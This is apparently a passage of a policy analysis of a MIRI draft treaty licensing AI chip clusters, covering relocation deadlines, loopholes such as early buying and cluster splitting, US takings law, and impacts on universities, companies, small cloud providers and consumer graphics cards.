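| Cluster size, in H100s | Staged deadline | FLOP before the deadline, smallest cluster | FLOP before the deadline, largest cluster | Largest cluster if it had 120 days |
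|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | 1 day | 8.5 × 10²³ | 8.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 10 days | 8.5 × 10²³ | 8.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 100 to 1,000 | 100 days | 8.5 × 10²³ | 8.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 16 to 100 | 2 years | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |

The staged schedule is far safer for large clusters. By the estimate MIRI's critic used, a site with 100,000 H100s that went unmonitored for 120 days could finish a training run twice as large as the biggest so far. The run would violate the ban on training from the first day, but no inspector would be there to detect it. Even under the staged schedule, the largest cluster in each group could exceed the 10²⁴ cap by a factor of six to nine before its deadline.

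For the smallest clusters, 120 days is the safer choice, since even a cluster of 100 H100s would only just reach the cap in that time. But officials may not be able to do the work that quickly. If there were 20,000 such clusters, they would have to deal with 167 a day to finish in 120 days, or 27 a day over two years. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities worldwide, and American officials were unable to approve a single laboratory in eleven months.

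The best schedule probably combines parts of each. Large sites should have monitors within days, because a few weeks' delay at one of them matters more than years of delay at an office. Every owner can declare its cluster within 120 days, since that takes only an inventory and a form. Owners of small clusters can have up to two years to move them if they hold a provisional licence in the meantime. An owner who would rather wait for space in a licensed site could switch the servers off and have inspectors seal them.

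A provisional licence would be safer if it limited the data going in and out of the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes sets of chips with fast links to each other but very slow links to the outside. Customers can still send text to a model and get answers back, but the chips can't work efficiently on a training run spread over several sites. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could impose this limit with small changes to existing equipment. The limit would not prevent a cluster of 100 chips from training a model by itself.

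Much of the schedule depends on work done before it starts. Scher and colleagues expect states to have already prepared sites for the relocated chips, trained staff and started tracking clusters above 1,000. Scher and Thiergart also list tracking and centralising existing chips among the jobs that have to start early. Without that work, officials would not know where to go by day 10.

### Buying early and splitting clusters

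If clusters that exist when the rule takes effect get easier terms, buyers will hurry to have one by then. Kaplow warns of this rush when a delay also covers new investments. Even without a rush, the world's stock of AI chips increases by almost half in 120 days at 3.3-fold annual growth.

The usual remedy is to set the cut-off at the date the government announces the rule. Massachusetts zoning law, for example, protects buildings that lawfully existed or had a permit before officials first published notice of the public hearing on a zoning change. If the government announced the chip rule a year before it took effect, only about 30 percent of the computing power in place on the effective date would get the easier terms. Anyone who bought chips after the announcement would know that the chips had to go to a licensed site.

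An international agreement makes the cutoff date harder to choose, because negotiations can last for years and drafts leak. The date of signature would be clear, but buyers could stock up on chips before it. An earlier date, such as the opening of formal talks, would discourage more of this buying, but it would bind people to terms that nobody had yet agreed on.

The company could avoid the rule more cheaply by splitting its cluster than by buying early. The week before the rule starts, it could send one of its three servers to a branch office, leaving 16 H100s in one building and eight in another. Both holdings would be exempt, and Article V's ban on splitting covered clusters would not yet be in force.

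The rule could also require any owner who had more than 16 H100s together on the announcement date to declare them all, wherever they are now. The company could still close its head office or sell a server for ordinary reasons, as long as it told the authority first. Scher and colleagues already want manufacturers' and distributors' sales records for the past few years, and these would show that the company had bought 24 chips and where the supplier had delivered them.

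Owners might also ship chips to a country that hasn't joined. The draft's approval rule for transfers also begins too late to prevent this. Governments would need to apply the transfer rule from the announcement, either through existing export controls or through a temporary law.

### When the owner has to be paid

Whether the US government would owe chip owners compensation under the Takings Clause depends mainly on whether the rule takes their chips or only restricts how they use them.

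If the government took existing clusters, it would almost certainly have to pay for them. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a scheme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop to support prices. The Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it takes goods, just as when it takes land, even if the owners keep a right to a share of any later profit. So the government could not avoid paying for seized servers by promising owners some of the rental income.

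In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a ban on selling eagle feathers was not a taking, even for artefacts people had acquired lawfully before the ban, because the owners could still keep, display or give away what they had. On that reasoning, the government could require approval for chip sales without paying owners.

For restrictions in between, courts use a balancing test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). They consider how much value the owner loses, whether the rule upsets reasonable expectations the owner relied on when investing, and what kind of action the government took. Owners of goods get less protection here than landowners. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court said that a rule removing all economic value from land usually requires payment, but it also remarked that owners of goods should know that new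 regulation might make their goods worthless.

Relocation is the hardest case. An owner who chooses a licensed datacenter, keeps title and logs in remotely loses convenience but keeps most of the value, so a court would probably apply the balancing test and might well find no taking. If officials collected the servers and put them in a government building, the owner could argue that this was a seizure like the one in *Horne*. Drafters can lower the risk by specifying the kind of facility required and letting owners choose one.

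Supervising a cluster on its owner's premises could count as taking property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that California had taken property by giving union organisers a right to enter farms, but it made an exception for reasonable health and safety inspections required as a condition of a permit. Periodic visits to a licensed cluster should fit the exception, but inspectors stationed there permanently might not.

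Danger alone does not always excuse the government from compensating owners. A 2018 federal rule required owners of bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire much faster, to destroy or surrender them without compensation. A federal appeals court rejected the owners' claim in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021) because the law already banned machine guns when they bought the devices, and the government had classed bump stocks as machine guns. The Supreme Court rejected that classification in 2024. Companies that bought H100s broke no ban, so the government would have a weaker defence if it ordered them to destroy working chips.

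Governments may want to pay owners even when they don't have to, because payment gives owners a reason to come forward. Scher and colleagues suggest buying chips outright, or subsidising electricity for owners who move their chips to monitored sites but keep control of them. They expect these programmes to be most useful for clusters of around 100 chips or fewer. Officials could also buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere.

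A million H100s would cost about $31 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. If the price of a given level of performance falls by 30 percent a year, buying them two years later would cost about half as much, but the chips would stay unmonitored until then.

Australia took a similar approach to guns after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996. It banned most semi-automatic rifles and paid owners to surrender them, collecting about 640,000 guns in a year for roughly A$300 million. Paying was partly a legal necessity, because the Australian constitution requires "just terms" when the federal government acquires property. Chips cost far more each than guns, but they have fewer owners to find and better sales records.

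A buyback can also attract new purchases, because if the government offers a fixed price for any H100, dealers will buy cheap ones to sell to it. To prevent this, officials could buy only chips that owners can show they already had on the day of the announcement, at that day's market price adjusted for age.

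## How would universities, companies and small cloud providers comply?

MIRI's draft bases an owner's duties on the size of its cluster, but the owner's losses would depend mostly on how it uses the cluster. Universities would mostly face extra costs, some companies would face legal trouble over private data, and small cloud providers could lose business to larger rivals.

### What universities hold

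Individual academics use few chips. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (graphics processing units, such as the H100) at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Among 2025 papers on language processing that reported their GPU count, only 11.7 percent used nine or more, according to *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026). Most of these projects would fit on one eight-chip H100 server, which is exempt.

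But universities pool their chips so that many people can share them, and the rule counts the whole pool. Syracuse University's *Research Computing Updates* announces two servers with eight H100s each, exactly MIRI's limit of 16. They are part of a larger pool with other GPUs, so the university would be over the limit. The University of Chicago's *AI Cluster* page lists only 14 H100s in the computer science cluster, but 144 slower cards bring the cluster's total memory to 8,032 GB, more than six times the limit.

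A few universities own far more. Harvard's Kempner Institute has expanded its cluster to 1,144 GPUs (John, 2026). The University of Texas has more than 5,000, with over 1,000 reserved for its generative AI centre, and calls this access "unrivaled in academia" (UT Austin, 2025).

A university supercomputer can exceed MIRI's limit of 15.8 petaFLOPS even if its published speed is lower, because supercomputer ratings normally use 64-bit arithmetic and the limit uses 16-bit. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) puts even the strongest university-owned supercomputers at roughly 0.1 to 10 petaFLOPS. Sixteen H100s reach about 15.8 petaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic but only about 1 in 64-bit, so a GPU machine rated at 10 could be well over the limit.

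### A campus cluster of 128 H100s

Suppose a university keeps 128 H100s on campus, in 16 servers that cost about $4 million at 2025 prices. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, so 128 would need about 154 kilowatts. At an assumed price of $200 a month per kilowatt, the university would pay a commercial datacenter about $370,000 a year in rent. Over five years, the rent would come to nearly half the price of the servers. The university would save on cooling and guarding its own machine room, but it would already have paid to build the room.

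A university with 128 H100s could also keep them on campus under weekly inspection, since the cluster would take nine days to reach the draft's cap on further training of existing models. An inspector making one visit per working day, 240 days a year, could cover four or five such clusters.

| Arrangement | Cost per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rent space in a licensed datacenter | About $370,000 | The university depends on a landlord |
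| Stay on campus with two resident inspectors | $300,000 | Too expensive to repeat at thousands of sites |
| Stay on campus with weekly visits | About $33,000 | Inspectors must trust the equipment they leave behind |

Weekly visits are by far the cheapest option. MIRI prefers to move small clusters mainly because they are in so many places. Under Article V, states must not spread chips over so many sites that nobody can monitor them all, and the treaty's technical agency can demand further consolidation.

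Moving the servers would change little for most users. Harvard's cluster is already off campus, in a western Massachusetts datacenter that Boston-area universities share. *SubMIT* (2025) describes a physics computing facility at MIT where about 800 of roughly 1,000 registered users are there for coursework, and the great majority of those work through a web browser. An Austrian humanities cluster, split between Graz and Krems, accepts logins from the national identity federation, according to *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026). A university could use the same method to keep control of its accounts while someone else housed the servers.

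Moving the data is harder. The University of Chicago's cluster has 483 terabytes of storage, and copying that much over a 10 Gbit/s line takes four and a half days. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting outside traffic. If inspectors set that limit at, for example, 100 Mbit/s, the same copy would take more than a year. Researchers would need another way to move data, such as disk deliveries logged by inspectors.

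### Students and patient records

Students often have poor access to campus clusters already. Teachers quoted in *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) said that researchers use most of their universities' computing centres and leave students to "compete for resources". *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (Roth and Posner, 2026) covers 102 German institutions that teach computer science. Of these, 61.8 percent ran their own clusters, though not necessarily with AI chips, and only 23 percent of those with clusters documented that students could use them. Institutions that restricted access also taught fewer practical skills, such as debugging programs and managing jobs. It is unclear which causes the other, since a department that doesn't teach these skills has little reason to open its cluster.

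Relocation alone wouldn't reduce students' access, since they would log in as before. But a licence that required a background check for every user would probably shut many of them out. The simplest remedy would be to leave two of the 16 servers on campus for teaching and move the rest, though Article V bans splitting covered clusters. An exception for a declared teaching machine with no fast link to the main cluster would weaken security only slightly. Two H100 servers bought on their own would be exempt anyway.

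Some campus clusters also hold medical data. The University of Utah's SCI Institute says the university spent $2.15 million on GPUs, in servers that staff can switch between open science and work that meets HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. HIPAA lets a university keep records off campus with an outside host that signs a contract accepting the law's duties.

The inspectors pose a bigger problem than the host. Under Article IV, anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP must give the treaty agency's staff supervised access to the training data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run. The 128 H100s could do that much computation in 22 hours. A medical school that used the whole cluster for a day to train a model on patient scans would have to give foreign officials supervised access to the scans.

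Scher and colleagues include some protection for sensitive data. Staff must log their access and may not take data away, and the agency can presume approval for medical technology. But the agency can also ask for copies of the model during and after training, and models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. A national inspector could review medical data for the agency, or the medical school could remove identifying details from its records before training.

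Most campus jobs would stay below this level. Syracuse limits jobs on its 16 H100s to three days because demand is high. Even a job that used all 16 for the full three days would reach only about 40 percent of 10²² FLOP.

### Paying for the move

Scher and Thiergart propose tax incentives or infrastructure support for universities, start-ups and other owners of small numbers of chips if they put the chips in large datacenters. Tax incentives would do little for most American universities, which pay little or no income tax, or for start-ups that aren't yet profitable. Free rack space or a grant towards the rent would help both. If 200 universities each had a cluster like the one above, covering their full rent would cost about $74 million a year.

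Scher and Thiergart also suggest giving these owners cheap access to good public machines, so they don't need their own chips. Their example is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), an American programme that gives researchers access to computing from public agencies and private companies. Its pilot has served about 900 research teams and educators since January 2024. In September 2026, the government awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The money pays for coordination, a web portal and user support, so the computing has to come from elsewhere.

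Some may come from the regional AI hubs that NSF, the American science-funding agency, plans to connect to NAIRR. Bennet (2026) reports in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* that the agency will start with ten. If the ten shared the $100 million equally and spent it all on chips, each could buy about 320 H100s at 2025 prices. That would be enough for two or three clusters like the one in the example, but would leave no money to run them.

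Public machines may also be too small to stay where they are. Jetstream's *Configuration and specifications* (2025) lists 96 H100s and 32 smaller GPUs in a cloud for academics. Under MIRI's appendix, a cluster that size would have to move into a larger site, even though it already does what the appendix recommends for small owners.

A shared machine is a worse substitute for a university's own cluster when the university is short of money. Allen and Taufer found that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71 percent of the users of national academic computing resources and took about three-quarters of the computing time. A small college that gave up its own cluster would have to compete with them for time. It would do better to move its chips to a licensed datacenter and keep the right to use them first. The National Research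 Platform, which ACCESS describes as community-owned, shows that institutions can pool hardware across several sites without a commercial cloud provider running it.

### Machines that mix AI chips with other processors

Many scientific computers combine servers with and without GPUs, so they would have to be split up to meet MIRI's request to keep AI chips apart from other computers.

Columbia University's *HPC Cluster Footprint* describes the university's Insomnia cluster, which has 90 servers on one fast network. Thirty of them contain 142 accelerators, and the other 60 have only ordinary processors. To separate the two kinds, Columbia would have to move the 30 GPU servers away from the other 60, along with some of the 2.3 petabytes of storage they share. A chemist who prepares data on an ordinary server and then simulates a molecule on a GPU would have to send the data between buildings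 at every step.

The licensing rules would affect chemists more than AI researchers. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) counted 7,399 jobs from 150 users in 12 departments over ten days on one university's GPU cluster. The departments of chemistry and of chemical and biological engineering together reserved about 61 percent of the GPU time, and computer science reserved 4.9 percent. The count is by department, so some of the chemists may have been training models.

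The drafters' doubt about whether separation is worth the trouble seems justified for Columbia's cluster. Inspectors could seal the 30 GPU servers, measure their power and network traffic, and leave the other 60 alone. Article VII of the draft also lets the agency restrict the precision of a chip's arithmetic to tell AI work from other work. A cluster restricted to 64-bit arithmetic would be slow at training models, but many GPU simulations use 32-bit arithmetic to save time, so the restriction would suit only some users.

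### Companies that keep their data in the building

A company that owns AI servers could often have rented instead. It may have bought them to save money, out of habit, or because a law makes renting awkward.

Hospitals can legally use outside hosts, as the Utah example shows, but they may want software that reads scans to keep working when the internet connection fails. Banks in the European Union can also use outside suppliers, but since January 2025 the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required them to keep audit rights over important suppliers and a plan for leaving them. Forced relocation would make that plan hard to write, because a bank could not move its chips back to its own site. Defence contractors have the strongest case for keeping chips on site. American arms-export rules treat showing weapons data to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, and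 the government almost never licenses such exports to China. Classified work must also stay in approved facilities.

A licensed room on the premises could address most of these concerns. The company in the earlier example would keep its three servers in the back room, fit a lock and a camera pointed at the racks, and let inspectors meter the power and the network line. Its data would not have to move. Monthly inspections would be enough, because the 24 H100s would take about seven weeks to reach the cap on further training of existing models.

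An inspector who made one visit each working day could cover about 20 such rooms a month. At a salary of $150,000, that comes to $7,500 a room each year, or 1 percent of what the company paid for its chips. If 20,000 owners chose this arrangement, they would need about 1,000 inspectors, costing $150 million a year before travel. That is a lot for one treaty agency, but the United States, China and other members could supply most of them from their own civil services and let the agency check a sample.

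The room would protect data only if the inspectors used the less intrusive methods in Article VII. Cameras and power meters reveal little about a patient or a bank customer, but the article also allows inspectors to rerun a sample of the company's jobs, which could reveal a lot. Most companies of this kind run existing models and never train large ones, so inspectors could limit reruns to owners whose power or network readings looked abnormal.

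Confidential computing may help a company that has to move into a licensed datacenter. Scher and Thiergart describe this feature of Nvidia's chips, which creates a sealed area where only approved code runs and the machine's operator can't read the data. They warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a highly capable state. The protection is probably good enough for a hospital worried that the datacenter's operator might look at its data, but a company designing missiles would want stronger protection.

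### Government laboratories and military clusters

Article V makes no exception for government machines. The supercomputer El Capitan, which runs simulations for the American nuclear weapons programme, has more than 40,000 of AMD's MI300A chips, which combine CPU and GPU cores. It could reach the draft's training cap of 10²⁴ operations within hours. A cluster that large would stay where it is, so the question would be who may inspect it.

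Article VII allows different checks at sensitive sites, with more automatic equipment and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues point to the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, which for 13 years let inspectors monitor the gates of former missile factories and weigh the vehicles that came out, but not enter. Inspectors could similarly measure a weapons laboratory's power, heat and network traffic from outside. The drafters think these measurements would give only clues, and that reasonable assurance would require some combination of inspectors, cameras and controls on the chips.

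If the agency can't get that assurance, Article VII requires the owner to switch the chips off. No nuclear power is likely to accept this for a weapons computer. But if the United States exempted its military clusters, China would exempt its own, and each would suspect the other of hiding a large training run there. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists AI chips in sensitive military facilities as a question for any scheme that monitors computing power.

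Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI datacenters in such facilities. That advice is easier to follow for new clusters than for existing ones. A government could put its military AI chips in a separate building on the edge of a base, with its own power supply and network line, and keep weapons simulations on machines without AI chips. Existing machines that run weapons simulations on AI chips, such as El Capitan, would still need a negotiated exception, perhaps with a cap on their number.

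MIRI's texts differ on whether governments should treat civilian AI datacenters as military facilities. The notes on the If Anyone Builds It website suggest that other treaties might forbid it, while the notes by Scher and colleagues suggest that other agreements might make it preferable.

### Small cloud providers

Small cloud providers would find relocation easier than other owners, since their customers already work remotely and many of the providers rent space in somebody else's datacenter. Their objection is that a licensing rule could strengthen the largest cloud companies' position in the market, because a large site can spread the cost of supervision over far more chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the cloud market outside China.

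The table divides the cost of two resident inspectors, $300,000 a year, by the number of chips at a site. It compares the result with the yearly cost of an H100, which is about $6,200 if the $31,000 chip lasts five years.

| Chips at the site | Inspectors' cost per chip per year | Added to the yearly cost of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | $2,344 | 38% |
| 500 | $600 | 10% |
| 1,000 | $300 | 5% |
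| 10,000 | $30 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | $3 | 0.05% |

The largest sites would need more than two inspectors, so the real gap would be smaller. Even so, a provider with 500 chips on its own premises could hardly match the prices of a company with 100,000.

Under MIRI's appendix, small providers would avoid this cost because clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into larger sites. But sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents may stay where they are, and many of those belong to the companies that small providers compete with. A small provider could end up renting space from Amazon, which would know how fast the provider was growing and could raise its rent.

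Mid-sized providers would not know whether they would have to move, so they would have little reason to invest in their buildings. The AI company Stability AI, for example, might own 5,400 of Nvidia's A100 chips, according to *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024). These equal about 1,700 H100s in speed, and the appendix has no rule for clusters of that size. The regulator could let these sites stay if they passed the same security checks as the largest ones, and promise not to move them for a fixed number of years.

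The drafters also need to say whether to count the chips in each cluster or in the whole datacenter. Harvard's cluster has about 850 H100-equivalents, not including its smaller graphics chips, so it might have to move if it is counted alone, but might be able to stay if the whole shared datacenter is counted. Counting the whole datacenter makes more sense because inspectors have to supervise the building regardless of who owns the racks. It would also let small providers stay where they are if they already rent space in a large datacenter.

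Online marketplaces for computing power would have more trouble complying. Akash, which lets customers rent chips from many separate owners, offered 85 A100s in 2024, and its team had trained at least one language model across that network. Used together, 85 A100s are a covered cluster because they exceed 16 H100s in both speed and memory. Akash would have to either gather the chips in one place, which defeats its purpose, or stop running jobs across owners.

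### Would licensing favour the largest clouds?

The terms in MIRI's appendix would probably favor large datacenters over small ones. Most of that advantage comes from costs that are the same for every site, though, and a regulator can spread those costs differently.

Regulators could fund inspections by charging a fixed fee for each chip rather than each site. The 1,000 inspectors in the earlier example would cost $150 million a year, or $7.50 for each of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips. A site with 100,000 chips would pay $750,000 and a provider with 500 would pay $3,750. The largest companies would object that they were paying to supervise their competitors, but supervising small sites protects everyone if forbidden training could most easily go unnoticed there.

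Several small providers could also put their chips in one licensed building and split the cost of its guards and inspectors, as the Boston-area universities split the cost of their datacenter. Ten providers with 500 chips each would pay $60 a chip for two resident inspectors, compared with $600 a chip if each provider hired its own two. They would still need separate cages and networks, so that none of them could see another's customers.

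The landlord should preferably be a company that doesn't sell computing power itself. Equinix and Digital Realty already rent datacenter space to competing clouds, so a regulator wouldn't have to create this kind of business. The regulator could give such companies priority for licences, and require any large cloud that houses a competitor's chips to charge published prices. Published prices alone would be weaker protection, because a cloud can also favour itself by being slow to add power or repair a network link for the competitor.

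These remedies address the cost of a licence but not the supply of chips. Article VI presumes approval for sales of chips within and between member states, which helps small providers grow. But it also lets the treaty's Executive Council limit the number of AI chips made each year to roughly what is needed for replacement and modest expansion. If manufacturers then sold mainly to their biggest customers, small providers would get few chips, even with cheap licences. The council could reserve part of each year's production for small providers.

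A regulator could also make the rules lighter for small buyers and put the heavier burden on the companies best able to carry it. The abandoned American export draft of March 2026 took this approach. It would have given purchases of up to 1,000 chips a fairly simple review, and required larger buyers to get clearance before applying for a licence, according to Capacity's *Washington* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have needed the same licences as their foreign competitors.

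## Should consumer graphics cards be covered?

Graphics cards for home computers draw video games by doing thousands of small calculations at once, and the same circuits can train AI models. One card's computing speed is far below MIRI's thresholds, but a few dozen in one building are as fast as a cluster that would need to be in a declared facility. Drafters can leave these cards out of the rule, or count them and exempt people who own only a few.

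### How gaming cards compare with datacenter chips

The RTX 4090 and its successor, the RTX 5090, are Nvidia gaming cards. The RTX PRO 6000 is a workstation card for engineers, film studios and small laboratories. The other two chips go into datacenters.

| Chip | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory | Memory speed | Link to other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 0.33 | 24 GB | 1.0 TB/s | 64 GB/s |
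| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 0.42 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 128 GB/s |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 8,061 | 0.51 | 96 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 128 GB/s |
| H100 | 15,824 | 1 | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Blackwell Ultra | 60,000 | 3.8 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s |

An RTX 4090 counts as a third of an H100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* lists its speed as 82.6 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Its matrix circuits are four times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, at about 330 trillion operations per second, and multiplying that by 16 bits gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 5,285. Forty-eight cards total about 253,700, just over MIRI's limit of 253,184, so an owner could have up to 47 and stay under it.

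The RTX 5090 reaches 419 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*, so 38 of them exceed the threshold of 16 H100s. At the January 2025 launch price of $1,999, they cost about $76,000, plus the computers to hold them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 that year. The lower price of gaming cards weakens MIRI's point that few individuals own that much hardware.

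The export formula probably overrates these cards. Multiplying matrices means adding up long lists of products, and training software usually keeps the running total in 32 bits to avoid rounding errors. *Puro-2B* (2026), which describes a small model that a low-budget laboratory trained on rented RTX 5090s, notes that the card's matrix circuits run at half speed in this mode. On that basis, an RTX 5090 is worth about a fifth of an H100, and it would take 76 to cross the threshold. But the formula uses a chip's highest theoretical speed, so legally 38 are enough.

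The main weakness of gaming cards is the slow connection between them. The RTX 5090 lacks NVLink, the fast connection that Nvidia builds into its datacenter chips, so its cards exchange data through the computer's ordinary expansion slots. Those slots carry 128 GB/s, compared with the 1,800 GB/s that NVIDIA (2025) lists for the Blackwell Ultra. The slower connection is a serious handicap for large models, which have to be split over many chips, but it matters less for small ones. The *Puro-2B* cluster ran a model of roughly two billion parameters at about 73 percent of the cluster's peak speed, by its builders' own measure.

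### Exempting cards by type

American export rules rely partly on what a chip is for. Under the rule BIS published in October 2023, a chip not designed or marketed for datacenters is exempt from control if its TPP is below 4,800. For such chips above that threshold, the exporter could notify BIS and wait for an answer instead of applying for a full licence. The RTX 4090 was above the threshold, so Nvidia made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, that was just below it. Nvidia had done something similar with its A800 and H800 datacenter chips, which were nearly identical to the models they replaced but had slower links, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026).

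A location rule could exempt gaming cards in the same way, with or without a speed limit. Owners could tell from the product name whether their card was exempt. A games studio with a hundred fast computers would not have to declare them, and nobody would have a reason to ask what computers people kept at home.

Exempting gaming cards is a problem because people also put them in server rooms. The *Puro-2B* laboratory chose RTX 5090s because they did more work for the money and because "policy and cost constraints" had put Nvidia's newest datacenter chips out of reach. At the rents it lists, $0.31 an hour for an RTX 5090 and $1.89 for an RTX PRO 6000, the gaming card delivers about two and a half times as many 16-bit operations per dollar. A licensing rule that covered only datacenter chips would push more buyers toward gaming cards.

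On paper, a warehouse of 1,000 RTX 5090s is as fast as 424 H100s. Running at half of the slower 8-bit rate, it would reach the draft's training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 55 days. Slow links between the cards would make this take longer, but if consumer cards were exempt as a type, the warehouse could run without any inspection.

Consumer, workstation and datacenter cards are hard to tell apart. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* explains that the RTX 5090 gaming card and the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card use the same silicon. Nvidia enables 170 processor cores in the gaming card and 188 in the workstation card, which also has three times the memory. An earlier workstation card, the RTX 6000 Ada, has a nearly identical datacenter version, the L40S. A rule based on how cards are marketed would let the manufacturer decide which of its products needed a licence.

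### Exempting cards by quantity

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues defines AI chips to include GPUs, as well as hardware "not originally designed for AI uses" that people can repurpose effectively. Under the draft, a warehouse of consumer graphics cards would be covered once it held 38 cards.

Many places that have nothing to do with AI would also be covered. A games studio where 48 developers each have an RTX 4090 would have a covered cluster, because the cards are in one building. So would an internet café with 38 RTX 5090s, and perhaps a student hall, depending on what "physically co-located" means. The definition also includes NPUs, the small AI circuits in recent laptops. Microsoft requires at least 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second for laptops it brands as Copilot+ PCs, which is a TPP of 320. A headquarters with 792 such laptops would be over the limit.

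Scher and colleagues clearly don't want to inspect offices full of laptops. Their 25 Gbit/s test for fast networks doesn't rule this out, because 48 desktops with ordinary one-gigabit connections already exceed it. The simplest fix would be to ignore computers that people use as their own, up to one for each person who works or lives in the building, unless someone networks them to run a job together. This would probably exempt the studio, the café's regular customers and the student hall, while still covering a warehouse with 500 computers and three employees.

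Exempting desktops that aren't working together would be difficult to enforce. It is hard to prove from a visit whether they are, and a studio's computers stand idle every night, when they could be used as a cluster. The exemption would leave thousands of ordinary offices alone, which seems worth the risk as long as clusters of desktops are slow. It should not cover any computer with more than two cards.

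### Does graphics memory count?

MIRI doesn't specify whether its memory limit includes the cheaper graphics memory on gaming and workstation cards, and the answer makes a big difference for workstation cards.

| Card | Cards needed to cross the line on speed | Cards needed on memory, if graphics memory counts |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 5090 | 38 | 41 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 32 | 14 |

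The memory limit hardly matters for gaming cards, because a collection of them reaches the speed limit first. But it can determine whether a small laboratory using the RTX PRO 6000 needs a licence. Suppose ten researchers each have a workstation with two of these cards. Together the 20 cards are about as fast as 10 H100s, well under the speed limit, but their 1,920 GB of memory exceeds the 1,280 GB limit.

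The purpose of the memory test suggests that graphics memory should count, because a model's weights fit in cheap graphics memory as well as in more expensive memory. Graphics memory is slower, but the RTX PRO 6000's runs at 1.8 TB/s, more than half the speed of an H100's. Drafters who accept this should write "graphics memory included" in the definition and rely on the exemption for personal workstations to protect laboratories like this one. A laboratory that put the same 20 cards into shared servers would need a licence.

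### Watching sales of loose chips

An owner can also build a cluster from chips bought one at a time, so the draft calls for reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent.

It isn't clear whether the figure of one H100-equivalent applies to each chip or to each sale. No gaming card reaches it alone, so if it applies to each chip, the shops that sell them can ignore it. If it applies to each sale, three RTX 4090s are just enough, with a combined TPP of 15,855 against the H100's 15,824, and a customer who bought three would be on the list.

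The draft does not require every sale of datacenter chips to be registered. The case for requiring it is that a complete record of who owns the chips would be easy to start and hard to reconstruct if the licensing threshold later had to be lowered. There are few sellers, the chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and nearly all the buyers are businesses that keep invoices.

The main argument against covering consumer cards is that a single chip outside a licensed datacenter can do little computation. Scher and colleagues calculate that one H100 would need 117 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, and about 32 years to reach the cap. An RTX 5090 would need about 76 years to reach the cap, even if it could sustain half its rated 8-bit speed. Registration also misses second-hand sales unless private sellers report them too. Extending it to gaming cards would mean processing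 a very large number of purchases to find the few that mattered.

American gun law suggests a middle course. Dealers keep their own sales records, which investigators can consult, and federal law forbids a central register of ordinary firearms. But a dealer must report selling two or more handguns to one buyer within five business days. Similarly, a chip rule could register every datacenter chip but have shops report only bulk purchases of gaming cards, for example ten or more of the fastest models to one buyer in a year. Most reports would involve games studios and computer builders, and most of those could be resolved with a phone call. This rule would be stronger than the draft's, but it would put fewer private people on a government list than the draft would if read literally.

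### Models trained over the internet

Even if no building held many cards, volunteers could pool theirs to train a model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes such community projects from a large company's training run across several of its own datacenters. Only the community projects use hardware that a location rule would leave unlicensed.

Slow internet connections are the obstacle to training large models on volunteers' graphics cards. Chips in a datacenter exchange data at hundreds of gigabits per second, while the links between volunteers carry hundreds of megabits. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 by the standard method over home connections would take 5,000 years. Developers have cut the traffic by having machines synchronise less often and send compressed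 updates. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) reports that volunteers with consumer hardware in one early project finished a training run in 22 days, when a standard eight-chip server would have taken more than three months.

The table compares later runs with the critic's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest datacenter runs. The Covenant-72B figure is based on the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word).

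| Run | Hardware | FLOP | Largest datacenter runs are bigger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 times |
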